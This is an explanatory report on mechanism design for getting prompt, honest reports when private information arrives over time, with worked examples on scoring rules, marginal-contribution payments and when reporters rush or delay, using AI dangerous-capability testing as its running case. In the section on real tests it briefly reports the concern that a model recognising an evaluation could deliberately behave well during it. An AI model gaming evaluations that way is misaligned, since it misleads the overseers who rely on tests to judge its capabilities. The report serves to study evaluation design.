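# Getting prompt and honest reports from people whose private information arrives over time

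## Write down what is to be learned, who knows it and what can be checked

Information elicitation is the study of how to learn what other people privately know when they may have reasons to stay silent, delay or lie. The principal is the party that wants the information and sets the rules for reporting it. The reporters are the people or organisations that privately receive the information and decide whether, when and what to report. For example, a drug regulator depends on the companies that run clinical trials, and a shareholder depends on the managers who see the sales figures first. Elicitation is harder when the information arrives in pieces, at times the principal cannot see, because a reporter can then hold a piece back for weeks and present it as new.

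The theory behind this is mechanism design, the branch of economics that compares sets of rules by what self-interested people would do under each. Leonid Hurwicz, who began the field in 1960, defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule announced in advance turns the messages into an outcome, such as a payment. The Nobel Prize organisation's page *Popular information*, on the 2007 economics prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, gives an example. Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy. They name prices at the same moment, and if Peter's is higher they trade at the price halfway between. If both named their true values, every worthwhile sale would go through. But Erika gains by naming somewhat more than her true value, and Peter by naming less than his. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best they can do is trade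 only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4.

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody can raise their own expected payoff by changing only their own choice. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is an equilibrium, which it is not under the halfway rule for the piano. Much of what follows concerns truthful equilibria, in which honest reporting is each reporter's best choice if the others report honestly. One set of rules can have several equilibria, some of them bad, so a proof that a truthful equilibrium exists shows that honesty is stable once reporters have settled on it, but not that they will settle on it.

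### Five things to specify

A designer should specify five things before thinking about payments: the target, the reporters, the arrival times, what the principal can check and when, and what the reporters gain or lose outside the scheme. One example is dangerous-capability testing, which checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something that could cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine such capabilities, including exploiting security holes in computer systems and giving usable help with a biological weapon. The paper distinguishes these tests from alignment tests, which check whether a system tends to use its capabilities harmfully. A developer can run the tests itself, give outside researchers access to the model, or bring in an independent auditor.

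The target is the unknown fact or quantity that the reports should reveal. "Can this model break into a company network of a stated kind within a day, without human help?" is a better target than "Is this model dangerous?", which is too vague to use because two honest people could look at the same evidence and still disagree. The target is even better if the designer names the body that will decide the question and the date of its decision.

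The designer needs to know what signal to expect for each reporter. A signal is one piece of private information about the target, such as one test result. The designer should consider how accurate each signal is and how much it overlaps with other reporters' signals. Two laboratories that use the same prompts will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

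The arrival time is when a reporter receives its signal, and prompt reporting means reporting the signal as soon as it arrives. If a principal knew that a test took exactly thirty days, it could treat silence on day 31 as a breach. In practice, a test run crashes and someone repeats it, or an analyst spends a week deciding what the output means. An outsider cannot tell that week from a week of deliberate waiting. A scheme that needs the true arrival date will therefore usually fail, because the principal does not have it.

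People who report may also have stakes outside the scheme. Shevlane and colleagues say that sufficiently worrying results should delay or pause a training run, so a developer that reports one risks delaying its own product. They add that results on dangerous capabilities often track a model's general ability, and that a rival who sees them may conclude that it has fallen behind and cut corners on safety to catch up. So even a public-spirited developer can have a reason to stay silent. The designer should put at least a rough figure on these stakes, because every payment has to compete with them.

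### Two questions behind the word "unverifiable"

People use the word "unverifiable" to mean either that the principal cannot check the report or that no one will ever learn the target. Either problem can occur without the other, and the remedies differ.

Research on reporting usually makes one of two assumptions, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) sets out. Either the informed party holds hard evidence, which it can withhold but cannot forge, or it makes soft claims, which can be true or false, and lying costs nothing. Kartik treats the two as ends of a scale. Most real cases fall between them: a tax authority audits some returns at random, a manager who wants to inflate profits has to put effort into falsifying the accounts, and some people simply dislike lying.

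A target is unobservable if nobody will ever learn its true value, which means nobody can score a report against it. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) uses "without verification" for cases in which the objective truth is hard to reach or does not exist, such as a survey that asks people about their own involvement in crime. Peer review, the subject of *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013), is another such case, because no later event reveals how good a manuscript was.

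| | The truth comes out later | The truth never comes out |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard evidence** | A house seller has a surveyor's report on the roof and may or may not show it. The first wet winter settles whether the roof leaks. | An injured plaintiff has medical records and may or may not produce them. The court never observes the true level of damages. |
| **Soft claim** | A forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Tomorrow it rains or it stays dry. | A respondent to an anonymous survey denies having committed any crime. |

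The court case comes from *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022). A plaintiff who holds a document can always act as if she had none, and the defendant has no documents, so he can only make claims. Hard evidence is more likely to exist at some levels of damage than at others, but this difference alone does not let the court tell the levels apart.

The column determines what kind of payment the principal can use. If the truth eventually comes out, the principal can wait for it and score even a claim made without evidence, as people do with weather forecasts. If it never does, the principal has only the reports and any supporting evidence, and must judge each report by comparing it with the others. The row determines which misconduct to worry about, since a reporter with hard evidence can mislead just by staying silent.

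Dangerous-capability tests can fall into more than one cell. The full logs of a test run come close to hard evidence, because forging them convincingly would take work, whereas the sentence "we found nothing of concern" is a soft claim. The target may also come to light in one direction only. If somebody uses the model to break into a network, that shows it had the capability, but if nobody does, the reason may be that nobody found the right method. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an early large language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly. A designer who wants to score reports on such a target has to arrange a time when they will be checked, for instance by appointing a panel to examine the model with full access on a set date.

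### A score under which the truth pays best

If the truth does come out, the principal has to decide how to pay for a stated probability. Meteorologists faced this problem early. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system" by working out which forecast would earn a good score, which they found easier than analysing the weather. He wanted a score that would give them no reason to state anything but what they thought.

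Paying a reporter the probability they gave to whatever happened encourages them to exaggerate. For example, a reporter who believes that an event has a 0.70 chance of happening and says so earns 0.70 with probability 0.70 and 0.30 with probability 0.30, an average of 0.58. If they instead claim to be certain that it will happen, they earn 1 with probability 0.70 and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reject the corresponding linear score for continuous quantities for the same reason, though they grant that it is intuitively appealing.

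A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which stating one's true probability gives the highest expected payment. It is strictly proper if every other statement gives less. (A flat fee is proper in the weak sense, since honesty costs nothing under it, and also useless.) The rule for all the calculations below is a variant of Brier's that also appears in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021):

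S = 1 − (q − y)²

Here q is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the target turns out to be true and 0 if false. The score runs from 0, for complete confidence in the wrong answer, to 1, for complete confidence in the right one.

To see why honesty is optimal, take a reporter who believes q and states some other number r. With probability q the target is true and the score is 1 − (1 − r)². With probability 1 − q it is false and the score is 1 − r². The expected score is

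q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The term q(1 − q) reflects the reporter's own uncertainty, and the statement doesn't affect it. The reporter controls only (r − q)², the squared distance between statement and belief, and that loss is zero only when r = q. Someone who believes 0.70 but states 0.56 lowers their expected score by 0.14², or 0.0196 points, from 0.79 to 0.7704.

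Brier's figures follow the same pattern. It rained on 3 of the 10 occasions in his table. A forecaster who announced a 30% chance every time would have received a penalty of 0.42, and one who announced 20% every time would have received 0.44. The gap of 0.02 is twice 0.1² because Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, which doubles every loss. The penalty for the actual forecasts in the table was 0.19, so the forecasters had skill in telling wet days from dry ones.

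Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) cites two public forecasting platforms, Metaculus, which uses the logarithmic score, and Good Judgment Open, which uses Brier's quadratic rule. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who calls an event impossible loses an unlimited amount if it happens. This is awkward when points are money, and is one reason to prefer the quadratic rule in a payment scheme.

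The principal can also choose the scale of the payments because, as *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* notes, a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper if one multiplies it by a positive number or adds a constant. At $20 million a point, shading 0.70 to 0.56 costs the reporter $392,000 in expectation, but shading it to 0.69 costs only $2,000. Small lies cost very little under this rule at any sensible scale, so a reporter with even a modest outside interest in a lower number will shade a little. The proof of honesty above assumes that the reporter has no such interest, that it cares only about its average payment and not about risk, and that the truth is eventually revealed.

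### Three tests and three reporters

This report uses one example throughout, with illustrative numbers. Before hearing any test results, the principal puts a prior probability of 2% on a model having a certain dangerous capability. Three reporters each run one test. The tests finish in months 1, 2 and 3, but the principal cannot observe when. Each test comes out positive 80% of the time if the model has the capability and negative 80% of the time if it does not, and the tests' errors are independent. Whether the model has the capability becomes known some time after month 3. One point of score is worth $20 million to the principal, because better forecasts lead to better decisions about releasing and guarding the model. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) uses the 2% and the 80% to study when reporters will wait. This report adds the months and the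 dollar value.

The forecast is the current probability of the target, given the reports received so far. Counting cases is the easiest way to compute it. Take 100,000 models like this one, of which 2,000 have the capability, and keep only those that test positive each time:

| Positive results so far | Models with the capability | Models without it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2.0% |
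| 1 | 1,600 | 19,600 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 1,280 | 3,920 | 24.6% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 784 | 56.6% |

A first positive result leaves the capability improbable, because false alarms among the many harmless models outnumber true ones by about twelve to one. Every positive result keeps four-fifths of the models that have the capability and only a fifth of those that don't, so it multiplies the odds (the probability that the capability is present divided by the probability that it is absent) by 4. Every negative result divides the odds by 4. One positive and one negative result therefore bring the forecast back to 2%. Schoenebeck and colleagues use this to show that a reporter whose signal is independent in the sense above can update correctly from the current forecast and its own result, without the history of earlier reports.

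Real tests depart from these assumptions. Testers who use the same technique to draw out a capability will all miss it when that technique fails, so multiplying by 4 for each of three agreeing results overstates the evidence they provide. Misses may also be more common than false alarms. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a model that recognises a test could deliberately behave well during it.

### Why honesty does not bring promptness

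Schoenebeck and colleagues define truthfulness and timeliness separately. A report is truthful if it moves the forecast exactly as far as the reporter's signal justifies, and a mechanism is timely if every reporter reports immediately after getting their signal. A proper scoring rule gives reporters an incentive to be truthful when they report, but it does not settle when they will report.

The example shows how much a reporter can gain by waiting. Suppose the principal pays each reporter $20 million per point of its own score S, for a single forecast that the reporter may submit at any time before the truth comes out. The first reporter gets a positive result in month 1. If it reports at once, it states 7.5% and its expected score is 0.930. If it waits until month 3, and the other two have reported promptly and honestly in the meantime, it can combine their results with its own. It might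 then state 56.6%, 7.5% or about 0.5%, depending on what they found, and its expected score averaged over those possibilities is 0.954. Waiting raises its expected payment by about $470,000, and the forecast it finally submits is still honest.

The delay harms the principal. Through month 1 the forecast is 2% when it should be 7.5%. If the second test is also positive, the forecast in month 2 is 7.5% when it should be 24.6%, and a decision to release the model may come in those weeks.

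A bonus for speed does not solve the problem by itself either. In the model of Schoenebeck and colleagues, a reporter can send a report before receiving a signal, and a principal who cannot observe arrival times cannot directly tell such a guess from a result. A reporter who wants the bonus could submit an invented result in week 1 and finish the test later. The payment therefore has to depend on both when a report comes in and how much it improves the forecast. This is the reason to pay reporters their marginal contribution, which is the value the principal obtains with a report minus the value the principal would have obtained without it.

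## Pay each reporter for what its report adds

Economists first developed marginal-contribution payment for decisions that affect several people, such as who should get a scarce item. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who published its parts in 1961, 1971 and 1973. The principal asks everyone what each possible decision is worth to them, chooses the decision with the highest total value, and charges each person for the loss their presence causes the others.

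Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, want a laboratory's rare mineral sample, which any analysis would use up. The sample is worth $500,000 to Alder and $1 million to Birch. The laboratory gives it to Birch and charges $500,000, the value Alder loses because Birch takes part. Birch gains $500,000, which is its marginal contribution, since the sample produces $1 million of value if Birch takes part and $500,000 if it doesn't. The value Birch claims determines whether it gets the sample but doesn't affect the price. If Birch claimed $400,000, it would lose the sample and the $500,000 gain. If the sample were worth only $300,000 to Birch and it claimed $600,000, it would get the sample for $500,000 and lose $200,000.

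Bergemann and Välimäki (2017) give the general reason in their survey, *Dynamic Mechanism Design*. After the charge, each participant's payoff is the decision's total value to everyone, minus an amount that its own report cannot change. So each participant wants the principal to choose the decision with the highest true total, and can bring that about by reporting truthfully.

### When private information arrives over time

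*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extended this idea to participants who keep learning. Bergemann and Välimäki's 2017 survey has an example that fits the mineral sample. The sample is still worth $500,000 to Alder at any time. Birch will learn next month whether the sample is worth $1 million to it or nothing, and today only Birch knows that the chance of $1 million is 60%. Suppose a dollar next month is worth 90 cents today. The mechanism runs as follows.

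1. Each company reports what it currently knows. Alder reports $500,000 and Birch reports 60%.
2. The laboratory works out the best plan. Giving the sample to Birch today is worth $600,000 on average. Waiting a month and then giving it to whoever values it more is worth 0.9 × (0.6 × $1,000,000 + 0.4 × $500,000), or $720,000, so the laboratory waits.
3. For each company, the laboratory works out the best plan without that company. Without Alder, it would give Birch the sample today, for a value of $600,000. Without Birch, it would give Alder the sample today, for a value of $500,000.
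4. The laboratory charges each company for what this month's decision costs the other. The wait lowers what Birch could have had alone from $600,000 to $540,000, so Alder pays $60,000. By the same reasoning Birch pays $50,000.

Next month the laboratory repeats the steps. If the sample turns out to be worth $1 million to Birch, Birch gets it and pays $500,000. Otherwise Alder gets it and pays nothing. Today, Birch's expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.6 × $500,000 − $50,000, or $220,000, which again equals its marginal contribution, $720,000 minus $500,000. If Birch claimed a 90% chance, it would get the sample today for $500,000 and make only $100,000 on average. If it claimed 5%, Alder would get the sample and Birch would make nothing.

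The general proof is short. Let W be the highest expected total value that the principal can reach from now on, given what everyone truly knows, and let W₋ᵢ be the highest total for everyone except participant i. The charge to i in each period is

(others' value now under the best plan without i − their value now under the actual plan) + δ × (others' best future after the decision without i − their best future after the actual decision)

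where δ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example. With these charges, an honest participant's payoff from now on comes to W − W₋ᵢ. If i lies now and tells the truth afterwards, the principal may take a different decision, worth V in total given the true information, and i's payoff is V − W₋ᵢ. Since W is the maximum, V cannot exceed it, and i's report does not enter W₋ᵢ. So the lie cannot pay.

The proof rules out only one lie at a time, which is enough because in Bergemann and Välimäki's model, if no single lie helps after any history, no sequence of lies helps either. This makes the proof much simpler, since participants who report repeatedly have many more ways to lie. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2008), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, point out that a participant can base each misreport on what it has seen so far, including its own earlier lies and what it has inferred about others. In Bergemann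 and Välimäki's model, honesty is optimal even for a participant who has lied before or who knows everything the others currently know. That participant may still regret an honest report later, when new information arrives.

The result also covers unobserved arrival times. Bergemann and Välimäki treat a participant that has not yet arrived as being in an inactive state, where no decision has any value to it. The participant leaves that state at a random time that only it observes. Hiding its arrival is then a form of misreporting, and the theorem shows that it cannot gain by misreporting, so under these assumptions prompt reporting needs no extra payment.

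The assumptions are demanding. Each participant's benefit must depend only on the decision and its own information, and one participant's information must not help predict another's. Economists call these two conditions "independent private values". Everyone must value each extra dollar the same no matter how much money they have, be able to pay, and discount the future at the same rate. The principal must also know how likely each participant's information is to change, and in what way, because the best plan depends on it.

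### Keeping the money among the participants

In the mineral example, the laboratory collects the charges, which are never negative, so it never runs a deficit. But partners who share a project may not want their money to leave the group. Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, designed transfers that add up to zero.

Athey and Segal start by paying each participant the value that all the others receive. Each participant's payoff then equals the group's total, so everyone wants the best decision for the group, but with three participants the scheme needs outside money equal to twice that total. Athey and Segal therefore pay only for changes. Each time a participant reports, the principal calculates how much the report changes the expected value to everyone else, taking the others' reports from the previous round as given. The participant receives that amount, or pays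 it if it is negative, and the others share the bill equally. The others have no reason to lie to lower their bill, because the changes caused by an honest participant's next report average out to zero whatever the others have said.

Csóka (2021) found in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* that this honest equilibrium can be fragile with three or more participants. In his example, a group decides yes or no on a project. "Yes" gives Blue and Red 4 each if their private state is high and 1 if it is low, and it costs Green 6, so the project is worthwhile only if both states are high. When both are high, a "yes" leaves everyone except Blue 2 worse off in total. The transfers therefore pay Blue for lowering its stated chance of a high state, at a price of 2 times the chance that Red stated in the previous round. If both state 100% in odd rounds and 0% in even rounds, each receives 2 in every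 even round and owes nothing for going back up in odd rounds, when the price is zero. Bystanders fund nearly all of these payments. Blue and Red don't need to agree on this, because once one of them starts, the other gains by joining in.

Csóka fixes the mechanism by processing reports one at a time. He prices each report using all the reports already received, including those from the same round, and charges the people it affects. For example, if Blue's report raises Red's expected value by $15 and lowers Green's by $5, Blue receives $10 under both Csóka's scheme and Athey and Segal's. Athey and Segal charge the $10 in equal shares to everyone else, whereas Csóka has Red pay $15 and Green receive $5. Whenever someone's report changes Red's expected value, Red immediately pays or receives the difference, so an honest Red has the same expected payoff whatever the others do. These guaranteed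 payoffs add up to the most that the group can achieve, so no coalition can gain by lying.

If several reports arrive together, the result depends on the order in which the principal processes them, and Csóka suggests averaging over all orders. Csóka and Viczián (2026), in *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem*, show that averaging also reduces risk, measured as the sum of the variances of the participants' payoffs. In one example, three farmers want the same calf, and each one's value for it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The payoff variance is 0.145 under the older one-round scheme that Athey and Segal generalised, and 0.032 with order-by-order transfers averaged over all orders. The variance of the transfers themselves rises from 0.161 to 0.265, because larger sums change hands to even out the payoffs. If public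 news also affects payoffs, the rule has to share out its effect too.

Csóka and Viczián's proofs assume independent private values and simultaneous reports. Csóka's own mechanism requires that each participant can report its news before anyone else can report something correlated with it. Two laboratories testing the same model for the same capability do not meet that condition.

### Why a shared target breaks the proof

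Now suppose Birch has examined the mineral sample and knows whether it is pure. A pure sample is worth $1 million to Birch and $900,000 to Alder. A contaminated one is worth $400,000 to Birch and $300,000 to Alder. Birch should get the sample either way and pay what it is worth to Alder. But Alder doesn't know its own value for the sample, so the laboratory has to work out the price from Birch's report. If the sample is pure and Birch says it is contaminated, Birch still gets it and pays $300,000 instead of $900,000.

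The proof fails because W₋ᵢ, the value the others could have had without Birch, now depends on what Birch says. The laboratory could ignore Birch's report and set the price from Alder's own estimate, which is $600,000 if both conditions are equally likely. Birch would then refuse to buy a contaminated sample, even though it values the sample more than Alder does. Bergemann and Välimäki note in their survey that efficient mechanisms generally do not exist when one participant's information affects how much others value the outcome. Exceptions require restrictive conditions, for instance that a single number sums up each participant's information.

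Reporters who test the same model for the same capability are in Birch's position. A positive result from any of them raises the probability that the model has the capability, and so changes how much releasing it is worth to everybody. Their results are also correlated, because they all depend on whether the model has the capability.

What rescues marginal-contribution payment here is that the truth eventually comes out. The principal then doesn't have to ask anybody what a report was worth. It can compare the forecast that included the report with the forecast that did not, and score both against the truth. (Scoring reports when nobody will ever learn the truth needs other methods, which come later.)

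### Paying for changes to a forecast

Robin Hanson's market scoring rule applies this idea to a public forecast. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2009) describes how it works. The principal posts a starting probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with another. Once the truth is known, each person receives the score of the probability they set minus the score of the one they replaced. They cannot affect the score they replaced, so a proper scoring rule still gives them a reason to state what they believe. The intermediate scores cancel when the principal adds up the payments, so the total is the score of the final probability minus the score of the starting one.

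The running example shows how large the individual payments can be. If all three tests come out positive and each reporter updates the forecast honestly, the payments at $20 million a point are:

| Result | Change in forecast | Payment if the model has the capability | Payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First positive | 2.0% to 7.5% | $2.11 million | −$0.11 million |
| Second positive | 7.5% to 24.6% | $5.73 million | −$1.10 million |
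| Third positive | 24.6% to 56.6% | $7.61 million | −$5.20 million |

The first reporter expects to gain about $61,500 from an honest positive report. But after one positive result there is still a 92.5% chance that the capability is absent, and if it is, the reporter owes about $106,000. A principal who uses this rule therefore needs reporters who can post a deposit and are willing to lose it even when they report honestly. The principal can reduce their losses by paying a fixed fee for taking part, without changing the incentives.

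Conitzer describes two further weaknesses. First, a probability may not convey the information behind it. Suppose two people each see one fair coin toss, and the target is whether the tosses match. Each alone can only report 50%, so neither moves the forecast, although together they know the answer. Second, someone who can move the forecast twice may bluff. Suppose the second coin instead lands heads 51% of the time. An honest first person who has seen heads raises the forecast slightly, and the second person infers the first toss and moves the forecast to 0% or 100%. If the first person has seen heads but lowers the forecast, the second person moves it to the wrong extreme, and the first can then correct it and collect a full point.

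Conitzer's marginal-information mechanism asks for the information itself. The reporters submit what they know, all at once, and the principal puts the reports in a fixed order and calculates the forecasts. Reporter i then receives

S(forecast from reports 1 to i) − S(forecast from reports 1 to i − 1)

where S is a proper score against the truth. Conitzer proves that honesty maximises a reporter's expected payment if the others are honest. The reporter's own report does not affect the amount subtracted, and a proper score makes the first term highest, on average, when the forecast uses the reporter's true information. The argument holds even for a reporter who has seen every report before its own in the order. It breaks down if the reporter has seen later ones, because it would then want to pass that information off as its own.

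Conitzer assumes that no new information arrives over time, so his result covers honesty but not promptness. The principal also needs an agreed prior and a model of everything that anyone might report. Conitzer admits that this is unrealistic and suggests that people with relevant facts report them in ordinary language, while skilled forecasters turn each new fact into a probability through a market scoring rule. In capability testing, laboratories could submit their logs, and a separate panel of forecasters could update the probability after each submission. Conitzer does not analyse the incentives in this design.

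### Three ways to divide the value of three reports

Before any test, the expected loss in the running example is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196 points. One test lowers it to 0.01877, two to 0.01672 and three to 0.01361. At $20 million a point, the first report is therefore worth about $16,600 on average, the second $41,000 and the third $62,200, for a total of $119,800.

Later reports are worth more because the capability is so improbable at the start. One positive result raises the forecast to only 7.5%, but three raise it above 50%. The signals are complements, meaning that each is worth more once the others are known. If the prior were 50%, the same tests would be substitutes, each worth less once the others are known, and the three reports would be worth about $1.80 million, $0.85 million and $0.66 million in turn. A designer therefore needs the prior as well as the tests to calculate whether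 the signals are complements.

The principal can pay by order of arrival, as the market scoring rule does. It can also pay every reporter as if its report had come last, which Conitzer calls the pivotal information mechanism because it copies the VCG charge. Or it can give each reporter the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders. That average is the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing what a group earns together. The expected payments, rounded to the nearest $100, are:

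| Division | First report | Second report | Third report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By order of arrival | $16,600 | $41,000 | $62,200 | $119,800 |
| Each as if last | $62,200 | $62,200 | $62,200 | $186,600 |
| Shapley average | $39,900 | $39,900 | $39,900 | $119,800 |

Paying each reporter as if it came last protects honesty best. Conitzer proves that a reporter then does best by telling the truth even if it knows all the other results, provided the others are honest. The Shapley average makes honesty optimal only for a reporter who does not know what the others found. If one reporter learns the other two results and submits all three as its own, its expected payment rises from $39,900 to about $95,100, and the other two reporters' expected payments fall to about $12,400 each. A principal who uses the Shapley average should therefore collect sealed reports.

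**Effort.** Tests cost money, so how the payment is divided determines who runs one. If each test costs $30,000, running all three is worthwhile, because together they cost $90,000 and yield $119,800. But under payment by order of arrival, a reporter who expects to come first earns only $16,600, so it doesn't test. The next reporter would then come first and earn the same $16,600, so it doesn't test either, and eventually nobody does. Under the Shapley average, each earns $39,900, and all three test as long as each expects the others to. The principal should therefore get commitments from all three before anyone starts.

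Paying each reporter as if its report came last can lead to too much testing. At $50,000 each, the three tests cost $150,000, more than the information is worth, yet each reporter would still run its own to earn $62,200. But this rule leads to the right decision when one reporter's costs are unusually high. If two tests cost $10,000 each and the third costs $55,000, the third is worth running because it adds $62,200, but a reporter who receives the Shapley average of $39,900 would not run it.

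Payment by order of arrival and the Shapley average both distribute exactly the improvement in the score, whatever the results. Paying each reporter as if it had reported last costs, on average, about $66,800 more than the information is worth. With a prior of 50%, the same rule would pay too little, about $1.98 million for information worth $3.31 million. If two laboratories ran an identical test, it would pay neither, because each report adds nothing to the other.

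The principal can recover the excess without harming honesty, because Conitzer's proof still holds if the principal adds to or subtracts from a reporter's payment an amount that does not depend on that reporter's own report. In the example, charging each reporter about $22,300 before anyone has a result brings the expected total back to $119,800. A reporter with costs of $50,000 would then stay out, but one with costs of $30,000 would join, and $62,200 would still depend on its report.

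### Signs that the division is wrong

Under payment as if last, the principal can use its own records to check whether signals are complements or substitutes, by comparing the total paid over many targets with the total improvement in the score. If payments are consistently higher, the signals are complements and the principal needs an entry fee. If payments are consistently lower, the signals are substitutes, and reporters with expensive tests will probably start to drop out.

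Another sign is a sudden increase in the number of reporters. When the results are complements, a laboratory that holds two of the three earns about $103,200 by submitting them under one name but $124,400 by submitting them under two. A principal who pays each reporter as if it had reported last should therefore ask who owns each one.

Under the Shapley average, the principal should look for reports that repeat other people's results, especially unpublished ones. The calculation also grows quickly, because the principal needs a forecast for every subset of reports. Three reporters require 8 forecasts, and ten require 1,024.

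The problem with paying reporters by order of arrival is visible in the dates of their reports. Nobody reports early, and reports bunch up just before the deadline, because a reporter can raise its expected payment by about $45,600 by moving from first place to last.

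## Make waiting unprofitable

Payment by order of arrival encourages all three reporters in the running example to wait, because the third report earns about 3.75 times as much as the first.

### When reporters rush and when they wait

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, worked out when this happens. They studied the market scoring rule, which pays each reporter for how much they improve the public forecast. Reporters had several turns in a known order. If their signals are substitutes, every equilibrium is "all-rush": each reporter reveals everything before the next one gets a first turn. If the signals are complements, every equilibrium is "all-delay": reporters reveal nothing for as long as the order of turns allows.

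The reason is easiest to see with two of the three reporters. Alice can report before Bob, after him or both, and Bob has one turn in between. Each reports truthfully on their last turn, because under a proper score they can't gain by lying at that point. Their two results are worth $57,600 together whatever Alice does first, so she wants the first move that leaves Bob with the least. If she reports at once, she gets $16,600 and Bob gets $41,000. If she stays silent, the amounts are swapped, so she waits. If the results were substitutes, the larger amount would go to whoever reported first, and Alice would report at once.

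The exact condition also covers partial disclosure. Let V(X) be the expected score of a forecast that uses the information X. Signals A and B are substitutes in the strong sense that Chen and Waggoner need if

V(A′ and B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A and B) − V(A)

for every A′ that reveals only part of A, including a version blurred at random, and likewise with A and B exchanged. Complements reverse the inequality. Partial disclosure matters because one result can contain both kinds of information. Suppose two laboratories have both found out whether a model can spot a certain software flaw, and each also holds half of what is needed to tell whether it can exploit the flaw. Either laboratory would publish the shared finding immediately and keep its half of the other one until its rival had reported. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) accordingly treats full disclosure and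 complete silence as the two extremes of Alice's problem.

The theorems also require that reporters can work out each other's signals from the forecasts. Chen and Waggoner proved the converses too. If signals are not strong substitutes, then for some set of reporters and order of turns, there is no equilibrium in which they all rush. Likewise, if signals are not strong complements, then for some set and order, there is no equilibrium in which they all delay.

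Chen and Waggoner also apply this pattern outside markets, to a question-and-answer forum where each person may post once. The prize goes to the post that lifts the asker's knowledge past a secret threshold. A person's chance of winning is proportional to how much their post adds to earlier ones, so people post as early as possible if their facts are substitutes and as late as possible if their facts are complements.

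Whether signals are substitutes depends partly on whether they are effects of the target or more like its causes, a distinction made in *The Structure of Signals* (2012). The results of three tests of one capability are effects, and their errors can be independent once the truth is fixed. But if one laboratory learns whether a model can find a flaw and another learns whether it can write code to exploit one, their results are causes of whether the model can break in. Chen and Waggoner prove that independent signals of this second kind are complements under both the quadratic and the logarithmic score.

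For effects, the choice of score can determine whether reporters rush or wait. Chen and Waggoner show that signals with independent errors are always strong substitutes under the logarithmic score. With that score, the second report in the running example would earn about 5% less than the first and the third about 17% less, so the reporters would rush. The delay comes from the quadratic score, which gives little credit for moving a forecast from 2% to 7.5%.

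Switching to the logarithmic score is only a partial remedy. It doesn't help with signals that are causes, and if the principal's losses are quadratic, the payments for information are not proportional to the losses it prevents. Chen and Waggoner also found that a principal can't always design a score that makes a given set of signals substitutes. Where the switch does work, it can make people race to report.

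### The race to be first

Schoenebeck and colleagues give two examples of speed that benefits almost nobody, because the public would have had the information almost immediately anyway. "Courtsiders" attend tennis matches and send the score to bettors a few seconds ahead of the broadcast. The US Open ejected 20 of them. A $300 million cable between New York and Chicago cut the round trip for trading messages from 14.5 to 13.1 milliseconds.

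One of their models, with dollar amounts filled in, shows how much a race can waste. Three laboratories look for an answer worth $1 million to the principal, who pays the full amount to the first one that reports it. Every $100,000 a laboratory spends raises its chance of success by 30 percentage points, so $333,000 makes success certain. If several succeed, each is equally likely to be first.

The best plan is for each laboratory to spend about $141,000. Each then has a 42% chance of success, at least one succeeds 81% of the time, and the answer's expected value exceeds the total cost by about $385,000. But at that level, another dollar of spending brings a laboratory about $1.91 in expected prize money, so they all spend more. They stop at $333,000 each, when together they have spent the entire $1 million. With diminishing returns to spending, Schoenebeck and colleagues find that the surplus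 left by the race shrinks towards zero as the number of competitors grows, while the best plan would keep about 30% of the answer's value.

Schoenebeck and colleagues propose the Fair Prediction Market for decisions with a fixed deadline. Everyone reports once, and the principal pays each reporter as if its report had come last. Conitzer proposed this rule to encourage honesty, and Schoenebeck and colleagues show that it can also lead reporters to spend the right amount on finding information. In the example, a laboratory now earns $1 million only if it finds the answer and neither of the others does. When the others spend $141,000 each, there is a one in three chance that both fail. An extra dollar of spending then raises the laboratory's expected earnings by exactly $1, so it gains nothing by spending more.

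The theorem assumes diminishing returns, reporters with equal abilities, and signals that are equally accurate and have independent errors. Under these conditions, an equilibrium exists in which everyone reports honestly and spends the amount that maximises total welfare among plans that treat all reporters alike. The principal doesn't need to know how accurate the tests are or how money turns into results. The Fair Prediction Market doesn't reward promptness, though, because any report before the deadline counts the same.

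### The Marginal Value Prediction market

Schoenebeck and colleagues reward promptness by measuring a report's contribution at every moment after it arrives. Their Marginal Value Prediction market works as follows for a yes-or-no target.

1. The principal announces the prior, the score S and a time weight h(t), which states how much a good forecast at time t matters. The clock starts on a date that everyone can see.
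2. A reporter submits the strength of its evidence, which is the probability of its result if the capability is present divided by the probability of that result if it is absent. In the running example, a positive result has strength 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a negative one has strength 1/4.
3. The principal multiplies the current odds by this number and publishes the new forecast, p(t).
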